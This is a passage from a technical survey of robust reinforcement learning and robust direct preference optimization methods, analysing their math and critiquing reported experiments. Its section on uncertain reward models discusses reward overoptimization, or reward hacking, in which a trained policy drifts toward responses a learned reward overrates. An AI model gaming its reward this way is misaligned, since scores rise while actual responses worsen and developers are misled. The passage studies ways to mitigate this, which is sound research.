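In their main test of reward robustness, on four simulated control tasks, ordinary and entropy-trained policies both earned high normal rewards, but only the entropy-trained ones did well under the worst-case reward. That worst-case reward is $\hat r-\log\pi$, and its expected value is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy. The test therefore scored both kinds of policy on the objective that only the entropy-trained ones were trained to maximize.

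A more independent test used ten small problems with five actions each. In each problem, the true reward could be any of five randomly generated functions, and the aim was to maximize the worst result over those five. For any such problem, there is a training reward that makes entropy training find the exact solution, but finding that reward can require already knowing the solution. Eysenbach and Levine instead looked for a training reward whose covered set included all five functions. On a scale where the best possible policy scores 1, their method scored 0.91. Choosing actions at random scored 0.60, and maximizing the lowest of the five rewards for each action scored 0.56. Their method scored below 1 because the covered set also contained many other rewards, which made the policy more conservative than the problem required.

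### Uncertain transitions

All the adversaries so far in this setting leave the transition probabilities alone, at least in the exact results. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, let an adversary change both the rewards and the transitions. Let $v(s)$ be the value of state $s$, the total discounted reward that the policy expects from there on. Without an adversary, it satisfies the Bellman equation

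$$v(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_s}\Big[\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big],$$

where $\pi_s$ is the policy's distribution over actions in state $s$.

Reward errors of length at most $\alpha_r$ in a state add the norm penalty $\alpha_r\|\pi_s\|$ from the first two-response example. This penalty depends only on the policy, so an algorithm can subtract it and train as usual on samples from the nominal environment alone.

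Now let the adversary also change the transition probabilities in that state by a vector of length at most $\alpha_P$. A change in $P(s'|s,a)$ affects the value in proportion to $\gamma\,\pi_s(a)\,v(s')$, the discounted value of the next state times the probability of the action. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the most damaging change lowers the value by $\gamma\alpha_P\|\pi_s\|\|v\|$. The robust value therefore satisfies

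$$v(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_s}\Big[\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big]-\|\pi_s\|\big(\alpha_r+\gamma\alpha_P\|v\|\big).$$

Derman and colleagues call this a twice regularized process, because the penalty involves both the policy and the value function.

The second part depends on the values $v$, which depend in turn on the policy and on the penalty itself, so it is not a fixed regularizer. Suppose a process has one state and one action, with a reward of 1 at every step and $\gamma=0.9$. Its ordinary value is 10. With $\alpha_r=0$ and $\alpha_P=0.05$, the robust value is 6.90 and the penalty is 0.31 per step. If the reward is 2, the penalty doubles to 0.62, because an error in the transitions can lose more value when the values are larger. No constant weight on $\|\pi_s\|$ gives both penalties, so the algorithm has to recompute the penalty whenever its estimate of $v$ changes.

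The same example shows a weakness of the penalty, which cuts the value by almost a third even though the only state can only lead back to itself, leaving no uncertainty about the transition. This happens because the adversary may lower the transition probability from 1 to 0.95 without assigning the remaining 0.05 to any state. Later work by Kumar and colleagues requires the altered transitions to be valid probabilities. According to Derman and colleagues, this gives less cautious policies but takes more computation.

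$\alpha_P$ must also stay within two limits to guarantee that the equation has a unique solution and that a best policy exists. First, it must be less than $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{N})$, where $N$ is the number of states. With 100 states and $\gamma=0.99$, that is about 0.001. Measuring the errors with a different norm can remove the dependence on $N$. The second limit is a minimum over pairs of nonnegative unit vectors. Derman and colleagues write that its meaning is unclear, but it equals the smallest transition probability in the state, so it stops the adversary from pushing any probability below zero. Many environments cannot satisfy this limit. In a grid where each step leads to a neighboring cell, for example, most transition probabilities are zero, so the limit permits no transition uncertainty.

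### What the regularizer saves in computing time

The attraction of the regularized form is speed. A standard robust algorithm solves an optimization problem at every update to find the worst case, while the regularized one only computes norms. Derman and colleagues timed both, along with ordinary methods that ignore uncertainty:

| Task | Ordinary | Regularized | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating one policy on a 5×5 grid | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
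| Finding the best policy on that grid | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 118.6 s |
| One learning update on a 10×10 grid | 0.0012 ms | 0.0077 ms | 30 ms |
| One neural-network update, balancing a pole | 0.25 ms | 0.83 ms | 7.7 ms |

On the 5×5 grid, the regularized evaluation was 2,740 times faster than the robust one and gave the same values, as the theorem predicts. On the 10×10 grid, robust learning took more than two minutes to converge, while the other two methods took less than four seconds. The speedup fell to about ninefold with neural networks, where other computations take up more of the time.

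The largest ratios are partly due to the robust method's use of a slow, general-purpose solver. Derman and colleagues cite specialized methods for some kinds of uncertainty that need only a logarithmic factor more computation per update than an ordinary update. The regularized form would save much less computation compared with those methods.

On the 10×10 grid, the regularized and robust policies both lost less reward than the ordinary one when the agent's moves were made increasingly random after training. In three standard control tasks, they also usually performed better than the ordinary policy when physical properties such as gravity changed. The exception was a change in the mass of the pole, where all three did equally well.

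It is not obvious why the regularized method helped in these learning experiments. The adversary had a separate budget for each action in each state, and all the budgets were equal, so the penalty is $\alpha_r+\gamma\alpha_P\|v\|$ for every action in every state. In a task that never ends, subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so the robust policy would be the ordinary one. The tasks in these experiments do end, so each additional step adds another penalty. This can favor shorter episodes, but it doesn't favor actions with more predictable results. To favor those actions, the designer would have to give the adversary larger budgets where the environment is less certain.

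## Robust versions of direct preference optimization

DPO trains a policy directly on human comparisons, so its robust versions let the adversary change the comparisons rather than the rewards. Each comparison has a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response a person chose. DPO-PRO lets the adversary change only the label. Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) lets it change the text as well, and Kullback–Leibler DPO (KLDPO) lets it reweight whole comparisons. Dr. DPO also reweights comparisons but gives more weight to those with low loss. Distributionally Robust Token Optimization (DRTO) reweights parts of the responses a model writes during reinforcement learning.

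The loss in the four DPO methods depends on a margin $m$, which is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for response $y_1$ minus the same quantity for $y_2$. DPO treats $\sigma(m)$ as the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$ if the person chose $y_1$ and $-\log\sigma(-m)$ if the person chose $y_2$. Training normally starts from the reference policy, where every margin is zero.

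### DPO-PRO: only the label can change

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that robustness should focus on the preference labels. Developers control which prompts and responses enter the dataset, and more data reduces uncertainty about them, but people's judgments stay subjective and inconsistent even with more data.

DPO-PRO needs an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer $y_1$, for example from several annotators or from repeated queries to a judge model. The adversary may replace $q$ with any probability $p$ within a χ² ball, which for two outcomes means

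$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho.$$

It can therefore move $q$ by at most $s=\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$. The expected loss is linear in $p$, so the adversary moves as far as it can toward the label with the higher loss, which is the label that the model considers less likely. This raises the expected loss by $s$ times the difference between the two losses. For the logistic loss that difference is simply $|m|$, because $\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m)=m$. So for each comparison,

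$$\text{robust loss}=\text{DPO loss}+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|m|.$$

If the full move would take $p$ below 0 or above 1, the distance to that limit replaces $s$. Kim and colleagues describe the extra term as a penalty on confidence where the preference is uncertain. For small $\rho$, the term's weight is largest at $q=0.5$ and falls to zero as $q$ approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose $q=0.6$ and $\rho=0.1$. Then $s=\sqrt{0.1\times0.24}\approx0.155$, and the adversary can lower the preference probability to 0.445. Plain DPO gives a margin of $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.405$, with an expected loss of 0.673, which the adversary can raise to 0.736. At a margin of zero, the loss is 0.693 whatever the label, so the robust objective is minimized there and the model learns nothing from this comparison.

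The absolute value has a corner at zero, like the lasso penalty, so it can make the best margin exactly zero. This happens whenever the adversary can push $q$ past one half, which at $\rho=0.1$ covers every $q$ from about 0.35 to 0.65. Outside that range, the robust loss shrinks the best margin but leaves it nonzero. At $q=0.9$, the target probability drops to 0.805 and the margin falls from 2.20 to 1.42.

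The code computes the worst $p$ exactly from the formula and uses it as a soft label in the ordinary DPO gradient, which adds almost no computation.

But most preference datasets have only one vote per comparison. Then $q$ is 0 or 1, $s$ is zero, and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. The χ² constraint divides by zero in this case, so Kim and colleagues multiply it through by $q(1-q)$. For users who still want robustness, they suggest replacing a label of 1 with $1-\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\rho=0.1$, the target falls from 0.9 to 0.805. Conservative DPO (cDPO), an older method that only smooths the labels, has the same target at $\epsilon=0.195$, but the gradients of cDPO and DPO-PRO differ on comparisons the model currently ranks incorrectly.

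### A noise test that rewards learning nothing

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 comparisons. They took the true preference probabilities $q^*$ from a reward model and mixed each with its reverse, so that the training probability was

$$q_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,q^*+\alpha\,(1-q^*).$$

They then trained a small language model, Phi-3-mini, and measured how often the reward model scored its responses above the chosen responses in the dataset:

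| Method | Win rate, α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

On this measure, DPO-PRO trails both other methods at $\alpha=0.3$, although the paper's text reports a lead at every noise level. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO-PRO trails them at both $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=0.3$ and leads only at $\alpha=0.6$.

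At $\alpha=0.6$ the noise reverses every preference. A response that people prefer 90% of the time appears as the preferred one in training with a probability of 42%, so plain DPO learns, weakly, to prefer the worse response. All the noisy probabilities lie between 0.4 and 0.6, where DPO-PRO with $\rho=0.1$ sets every target margin to zero. The reference policy therefore already minimizes the robust objective. That is a good outcome when most of the labels favor the worse response, and the win rates rise with $\rho$, as one would expect if ignoring the data helps. At $\alpha=0.3$ the labels still tend to favor the better response. The same radius then sets the target to zero for every pair whose true probability is between about 12% and 88%, and the win rate falls.

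The robust guarantee does not explain this. When the true probability is 0.9, its χ² divergence from the noisy probability is 0.26 at $\alpha=0.3$ and 0.95 at $\alpha=0.6$, both well above the radius of the largest ball in the experiment. Any penalty that kept the model near its starting point should have helped at $\alpha=0.6$. The experiment lacks comparisons with the model before DPO, DPO with a larger $\beta$, and cDPO.

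The gain without added noise, from 29.8% to 32.6% at the smallest radius, is more interesting because DPO-PRO was correcting only any overconfidence DPO has on clean probabilities. Comparing DPO-PRO with a constant penalty on $|m|$ would test whether the dependence on $q$ matters in this case.

A second test involved a maternal health program in India run by the nonprofit ARMMAN. A language model wrote reward functions that determine which mothers receive a limited number of phone calls, and a judge model compared the resulting allocations. Without noise, DPO won 55.0% of its comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With $\alpha=0.3$, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Protection against noise can explain a smaller fall but not a rise of almost 29 points, so the results probably vary considerably from run to run. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim,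 Verma and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same program, reports that DPO-PRO does about as well as a method that refines each reward function through repeated simulation, with much less computation per request.

### WDPO: from a Wasserstein ball to a squared gradient

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) presents WDPO, which is meant to protect against differences between the people who supplied the comparisons and the people who later use the model. The WDPO adversary may change the prompt, either response or the label, as long as the new distribution stays within a Wasserstein ball.

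Nobody can search that ball at the scale of a language model, so the algorithm relies on the gradient-penalty theorem of Gao and colleagues and adds their penalty, the root mean square of the gradient norms, to the DPO loss. The penalty's weight is the ball's radius in the theorem, but the algorithm treats the weight $\rho_0$ as a tuned hyperparameter, with values from 50 to 100 in one set of experiments and from 0.005 to 0.01 in others. Such different values are plausible because gradients have different scales in different models, but no one could infer a belief about users from them.

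The code departs from the theorem in two more ways. It differentiates with respect to the embeddings of the tokens. And each processor handles only a few examples at once, which makes the root mean square very noisy, so the code drops the root and minimizes

$$\ell(z_i)+\rho_0\|\nabla\ell(z_i)\|^2$$

for each example. Xu and colleagues justify this with the inequality $\sqrt x\le x$, which holds only for $x\ge1$. The squared penalty does have a robust reading of its own. To first order, it is what an adversary gains if it pays a price of $1/(4\rho_0)$ per unit of squared distance. But a fixed price implies a radius that changes during training, so the code no longer solves the problem in the theorem.

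A more basic problem is that the gradient penalty has no term for changing the label, because the label is either 0 or 1. When a new group of users has different preferences, the text can stay the same while the labels change. The adversary in the theory can produce that shift at some transport cost, but the one in the code cannot.

### KLDPO: weights from a tuned temperature

The KLDPO adversary reweights comparisons within a KL ball. The code gives comparison $i$, with loss $\ell_i$, a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, the exponential tilting that solves the KL problem. The algorithm also subtracts the average loss from each $\ell_i$, but this has no effect once the weights are normalized. The code fixes $\tau$ rather than the radius, and it computes the weights within each batch of 64 or 128 comparisons rather than over the whole dataset.

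The larger experiments use very low temperatures. Xu and colleagues set $\tau=0.005$ for their models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. If one comparison in a batch has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693, and another has a margin of 0.1 and a loss of 0.644, the first gets 1.6 times the weight of the second at $\tau=0.1$, but about 17,000 times the weight at $\tau=0.005$. If the losses in a batch are spread even this much, each step at the lower temperature trains on little more than the hardest comparison.

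### The proved error rates

Xu and colleagues prove that, with $n$ training examples, the parameters learned by WDPO and KLDPO differ from the solution to the robust problem on the true data distribution by an error of order $n^{-1/4}$. For plain DPO, the error relative to its own solution on that distribution is of order $n^{-1/2}$. If these bounds are tight, halving the error takes four times as much data with plain DPO and sixteen times as much with the robust methods.

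The slower rate comes from the method of proof. Sampling error changes the robust loss by an amount of order $n^{-1/2}$. The loss curves upward at least as fast as a quadratic, so a gap of that size limits the *squared* error in the parameters, and taking the square root gives $n^{-1/4}$. For plain DPO, one can avoid the square root by working directly with the gradient at the solution. That argument fails for the robust loss because the worst distribution changes with the parameters. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof would give a faster rate. For KLDPO, the constant in the bound grows exponentially with the largest possible loss.

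The theorems assume a log-linear policy,

$$\pi_\theta(y|x)\propto e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)},$$

in which training adjusts the weights $\theta$ on a fixed list of features $\psi$. They also assume that, under every distribution in the ball, the two responses in a comparison differ along every direction of the feature space. Xu and colleagues consider the first assumption standard and the second moderately restrictive. A language model learns its own features, and in any case the theorems describe the exact robust objectives, which the code does not minimize.

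### Tests under shifted preferences

In the emotion test, a classifier scored short texts for anger and fear. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on comparisons from a reward that was one-tenth anger and nine-tenths fear, then evaluated it on rewards that gave more weight to anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got sharply worse as the mixture shifted. WDPO and KLDPO performed fairly consistently and beat DPO under larger shifts.

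For the simple weighted average of the two scores, each model's result is a straight line from its average fear score to its average anger score. A model that has learned less about producing fear would probably have a flatter line. The robust runs lasted 40 epochs (passes through the data), so DPO with fewer epochs or a larger $\beta$ might look just as robust, but the test does not include either variant.

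The second test used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 objectives, such as honesty and verbosity. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of objectives and evaluated it on five. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five, in all three training setups. In one setup, the training objectives were helpfulness and correctness, which are among the five, so the robust methods won even on the objectives DPO was trained on. A robust objective normally gives up some performance on the training distribution in exchange for a better worst case, so gains on every objective look more like the result of reduced overfitting. All these models were trained for four epochs, whereas DPO did best at two in the next experiment.

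That experiment is the only one with early stopping. For each prompt, ArmoRM picked the best and worst of ten responses, and Xu and colleagues tested the trained models on six public benchmarks. The table shows three of them and the average of all six, with the better setting for each robust method by that average:

| Parameters | Method | Following instructions (IFEval) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Multistep reasoning (MUSR) | Average of six |
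|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | DPO, six epochs | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 1 billion | DPO, stopped at two | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 1 billion | WDPO | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 1 billion | KLDPO | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 3 billion | DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | WDPO | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 3 billion | KLDPO | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 8 billion | DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
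| 8 billion | KLDPO | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

For the smallest model, stopping early improved results about as much as then adding either adversary did, and nearly all of the robust methods' advantage came from IFEval. KLDPO gained much more on the larger models. But after plain DPO, the largest model solved only 3% of mathematics problems, while the smallest solved 8%. DPO had probably damaged the largest model, and KLDPO damaged it less. WDPO has no result at 8 billion parameters because its second gradient computation was too computationally demanding. All the Llama runs used $\beta=0.01$, which ties the policy only loosely to the reference.

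The benchmarks also have correct answers, so they do not test what happens when users want something different.

KLDPO may have a real effect here, but the experiment can't settle this because it doesn't compare KLDPO with the original Llama models, DPO with a larger $\beta$, or random weights as concentrated as KLDPO's. If random weights did as well, it would not matter that KLDPO gives the most weight to the hardest preference comparisons.

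### Dr. DPO favors the comparisons that fit

Dr. DPO, from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, targets comparisons with flipped labels. Its objective is

$$-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[e^{-\ell/\beta'}\big]=\min_P\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\beta'\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)\big\}.$$

This is the KLDPO formula with two signs reversed. Wu and colleagues present it as a worst case because they maximize over distributions, but what they maximize is the log-likelihood, which is minus the loss. The chosen distribution is therefore the one most favorable to the model. For two comparisons with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the weights are:

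| Method | Temperature | Weight at loss 0.1 | Weight at loss 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dr. DPO | 1 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| KLDPO | 1 | 0.58 | 1.42 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| KLDPO | 0.1 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

At the default $\beta'=1$, $e^{-\ell}$ is the probability that the model gives to the observed label. Dr. DPO then maximizes the average of that probability, while DPO maximizes the average of its logarithm. This replaces the logistic loss with one that levels off at 1, whereas the KL adversary replaced it with the steeper exponential loss. If the model disagrees with a label by a margin of 5, the gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.993 in DPO and 0.007 in Dr. DPO, before the weights are normalized. The smaller gradient is useful if the label is wrong, but if the label is right, the model will hardly learn from its mistake.

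Wu and colleagues also state an upper bound on the loss under any distribution in a KL ball. Their proof bounds the log-likelihood from above, which bounds the loss from below, so it does not establish the upper bound.

The experiments do support the method as a defense against wrong labels. Wu and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues and flipped up to 40% of the labels. They compared Dr. DPO with cDPO and with rDPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed flip rate:

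| Method | Ranking accuracy, no flips | 40% flipped | Win rate, no flips | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the gain when no labels are flipped to errors already in the dataset. Oddly, Dr. DPO's win rate rises when 40% of the labels are wrong, and a few more training runs would show whether that is chance. The shape of the loss could explain the gains without an ambiguity set. A comparison with DPO that discards a fixed share of the highest-loss preference pairs is missing and would be useful.

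The sign also affects the DPO-PRO experiments. Kim and colleagues write the Dr. DPO objective with $+\ell$ in the exponent, which makes it the KLDPO objective. If their code follows their formula, the "Dr. DPO" row in their results is for a method that puts the most weight on the noisiest labels.

### Is plain DPO already robust?

Wu and colleagues make a broader claim, that DPO is already robust to low-quality examples. They mean poor text in the earlier fine-tuning stage, which produces a poor reference policy. Their argument starts from

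$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\eta.$$

This has the ball and the exponential weights of KL-robust optimization, and its solution leads to the DPO loss. They conclude that DPO implicitly optimizes for a worst-case distribution within radius $\eta$, with

$$\beta=\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(r)/(2\eta)},$$

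so that a smaller $\beta$ means a larger radius and more robustness.

But the distribution in this problem is the policy, which moves toward high reward with no adversary opposing it. The formula for $\beta$ is also, in general, only an approximation for small radii. In the earlier example with rewards $(1,0)$ and a uniform reference, it gives 1.06 when the true $\beta$ is 1, and 0.42 when the true $\beta$ is 0.1.

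The KL penalty does correspond to an adversary, but one that changes the rewards, and a larger $\beta$ lets it make larger changes. So the two accounts give opposite advice about $\beta$. Both can be useful, because the policy should stay close to the reference when the reward is unreliable and be free to leave it when the reference is unreliable. Wu and colleagues' experiments concern an unreliable reference, where a smaller $\beta$ helps by weakening the pull toward a bad model. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 entirely on low-quality movie reviews before DPO, $\beta=0.01$ worked better than $\beta=0.1$, and on the dialogue data the best $\beta$ fell as they put more rejected responses into the fine-tuning stage.

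### DRTO: reweighting parts of a response

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) applies the same tools to reinforcement learning. It starts from Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which uses a DPO-trained model to reward each token and updates the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is a standard algorithm that makes tokens more likely if they led to better results than expected.

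DRTO cuts each response into at most eight spans, at tokens the model gave a probability below 5%. Such tokens often start a new step in the reasoning. The adversary reweights the spans in a batch of 256 responses, within a KL radius of 0.01 or a χ² radius of 0.1. Unlike KLDPO, the KL version solves for the temperature that matches the radius in every batch. The χ² version minimizes the mean of the span losses plus $\sqrt{0.1}$ times their standard deviation.

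Both adversaries change the weights only mildly: a span whose loss is one standard deviation above average gets about 14% extra weight in the KL version and 32% in the χ² version. At the start of each update, the PPO loss on a token is the negative of its advantage, which measures how much better than expected the token was. High-loss spans are therefore those that went worse than expected, so DRTO makes the model learn somewhat more from failures than from successes.

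Jin and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 mathematics problems:

| Test | RTO | DRTO with χ² | DRTO with KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.2% | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| The same, with a prompt to reason step by step | 74.4% | 79.5% | 77.4% |
| The same, in Spanish | 66.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Competition problems (MATH-500) | 18.0% | 22.4% | 18.8% |
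| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 26.3% | 27.3% | 26.3% |

The gain is largest on GSM8K, the test closest to the training data, and small on Spanish and on science. Protection against distribution shift should produce the opposite pattern. The adversary also could not have produced these shifts, since it only reweights English solutions that the model has just written. But DRTO had no advantage when Jin and colleagues trained and tested on GSM8K itself (79.8% and 80.1%, against 80.2% for RTO), a result that favors the robust reading.

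DRTO also improved on RTO in most programming tests, but RTO was a weak baseline there. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, RTO scored 60.6%, KL-DRTO 70.2% and supervised fine-tuning 69.4%. On the harder LiveCodeBench, KL-DRTO and supervised fine-tuning tied at 40.5%.

Other experiments test parts of the method separately. Treating each response as a single span lowered the χ² version's MATH-500 score from 22.4% to 18.6%, so dividing responses into spans seems to matter. Adding the χ² adversary to plain PPO, without RTO's token rewards, raised the GSM8K score from 73.2% to 77.4% but lowered the MATH-500 score from 17.0% to 14.2%.

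All of these results come from one training run per method. In the mathematics experiments, DRTO also used a KL coefficient of 0.005 and collected 512 responses at a time, while RTO used 0.01 and 256. Either difference could affect accuracy, and the experiments don't include RTO with DRTO's settings. Jin and colleagues list "the lack of formal guarantees against adversarial or worst-case safety failures" among the limitations. The theorems bound the loss over reweightings of spans in the current batch, so they don't cover dangerous responses that the model has not written in that batch.

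## Uncertain reward models in RLHF: pessimism, ensembles and the supervised loss

The robust versions of DPO let an adversary change or reweight the comparisons. A finite dataset never fully determines the reward, so one can instead keep the comparisons fixed and let the adversary choose among the reward models consistent with them. The worst case then becomes the supervised fine-tuning loss, a penalty for disagreement among reward models, or a χ² penalty on the policy, depending on what limits the adversary.

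These methods all aim to prevent reward overoptimization, also called reward hacking. A policy trained on a learned reward drifts toward responses that the reward overrates. Eventually, the learned reward keeps rising while the responses get worse.

### An adversary that must fit the comparisons

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, train the policy against an adversary that picks a whole reward model $r$:

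$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)+L(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $L(r)$ is the average loss of the reward model $r$ on the human comparisons. The adversary chooses a reward model that gives the policy a low score, subject to a penalty for fitting the comparisons poorly. A small $\eta$ makes this penalty large and keeps the adversary close to the best-fitting models. Without the baseline policy $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$, the adversary could lower every reward by the same amount without increasing the penalty.

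Suppose the data contain a single comparison, and the model can also give a third response that nobody compared with anything. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the rejected response has probability zero, no matter how the policy divides the rest between the other two. A policy can therefore minimize the loss while giving the third response half the probability, even if that response is terrible. In the robust objective, the adversary can lower the third response's reward without fitting the data any worse, so the robust policy always gives the chosen response.

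### How the supervised loss appears

The max-min problem is hard to solve directly because each policy has its own worst reward model. Suppose for now that one can swap the order, so that the adversary picks $r$ first and the policy responds. The best response is the familiar $\pi_r\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and its penalized reward is $\beta\log Z_r$, where $Z_r=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$. What remains is a minimization over reward models:

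$$\min_r\Big\{\eta\big(\beta\log Z_r-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r]\big)+L(r)\Big\}.$$

As in the derivation of DPO, $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z_r$. Substituting this cancels $\log Z_r$ and turns $L(r)$ into the DPO loss. Apart from a constant, the objective is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y|x)\big].$$

The second term is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which trains the model to imitate the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues use the dataset's chosen responses as the baseline, so their method, regularized preference optimization (RPO), adds one standard term to DPO. They point out that $\beta$ in DPO affects only the size of each comparison's gradient, while the SFT term also changes the gradient's direction.

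The equivalence holds only between solutions. For other policies, the RPO loss is not the worst-case reward, so one can't use the training loss to certify a policy's worst-case reward.

### When the order matters

The swap requires the set of reward models to be convex, or nearly so, meaning that if it contains two reward models, it should also contain their average. Neural networks with a fixed architecture don't generally satisfy this, and *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the protection can then disappear.

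In their example, a prompt has four possible responses. With 100 comparisons, the numbers are:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Reward under the rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |
| D | 49% | 0 | 0 |

The set contains only the true reward and its rival. About 13% of the time, neither B nor C appears in any comparison. Both models then fit the data equally well and have the same supervised loss, so RPO may select the wrong one for any value of $\eta$. With $\beta=0.1$, the resulting policy outputs C 60% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.255.

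The original max-min problem has a much better solution. Its policy must do well under both models, so it gives A 97% of the time, and it earns almost 0.50. RPO would find the same policy if the set also contained the average of the two models, which rates B and C at 0.5 each, because the policy for that average makes A far more likely and so has a lower supervised loss. Without the average, RPO ends up with a policy that favors one of the two rare responses.

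### The guarantee and the experiments

For the max-min policy, Liu and colleagues prove that its true reward falls short of any comparison policy $\pi$ by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota+4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{4\sqrt N},$$

with high probability. $N$ is the number of comparisons, $R$ the range of the reward, and $\iota$ a measure of how complex the reward models are. $C$ measures how much larger a reward model's errors can be on the comparison policy's responses than on the data. The true reward must be one of the candidate models. If the set is also convex in the sense above, the guarantee carries over to RPO.

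The bound is useful because $C$ concerns only the policy one wants to match, so the data need not cover bad responses. Its numerical value is less useful. With $R=5$, $C=1$ and 60,000 comparisons, the bound exceeds 100 even if $\iota$ is only 1, although no policy can fall short by more than 5.

The experiments used two models, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred RPO's response to DPO's in 56% of cases for the Mistral model and 54% for the Gemma model. With 150 prompts per comparison, the standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is far from chance. RPO also scored slightly higher on two public chat benchmarks. On one of them, AlpacaEval 2.0, its length-adjusted win rate was 23.3% against DPO's 21.2% for the Mistral model, and 15.5% against 15.4% for the Gemma model.

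Liu and colleagues also report that DPO steadily lowered the probability of the chosen responses during training and that RPO reduced this effect. They read the decline as a sign of overoptimization. That is plausible, but RPO directly trains the model to raise those probabilities, so they would rise whether or not it prevented overoptimization. They chose $\eta=0.005$ by comparing results on held-out data rather than deriving it from the theorem.

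### Disagreement among reward models

Developers sometimes train several reward models and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. They can average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from one adversary.

Let $p$ be the distribution of plausible rewards for a single response, such as equal weight on each ensemble member's score. The adversary may replace $p$ with any distribution $Q$ at a price of $\tau$ per unit of KL divergence. This is the exponential-weights problem from data reweighting with the sign reversed, because the adversary now wants low rewards instead of high losses. Its solution gives an effective reward to use in ordinary RLHF:

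$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}=-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

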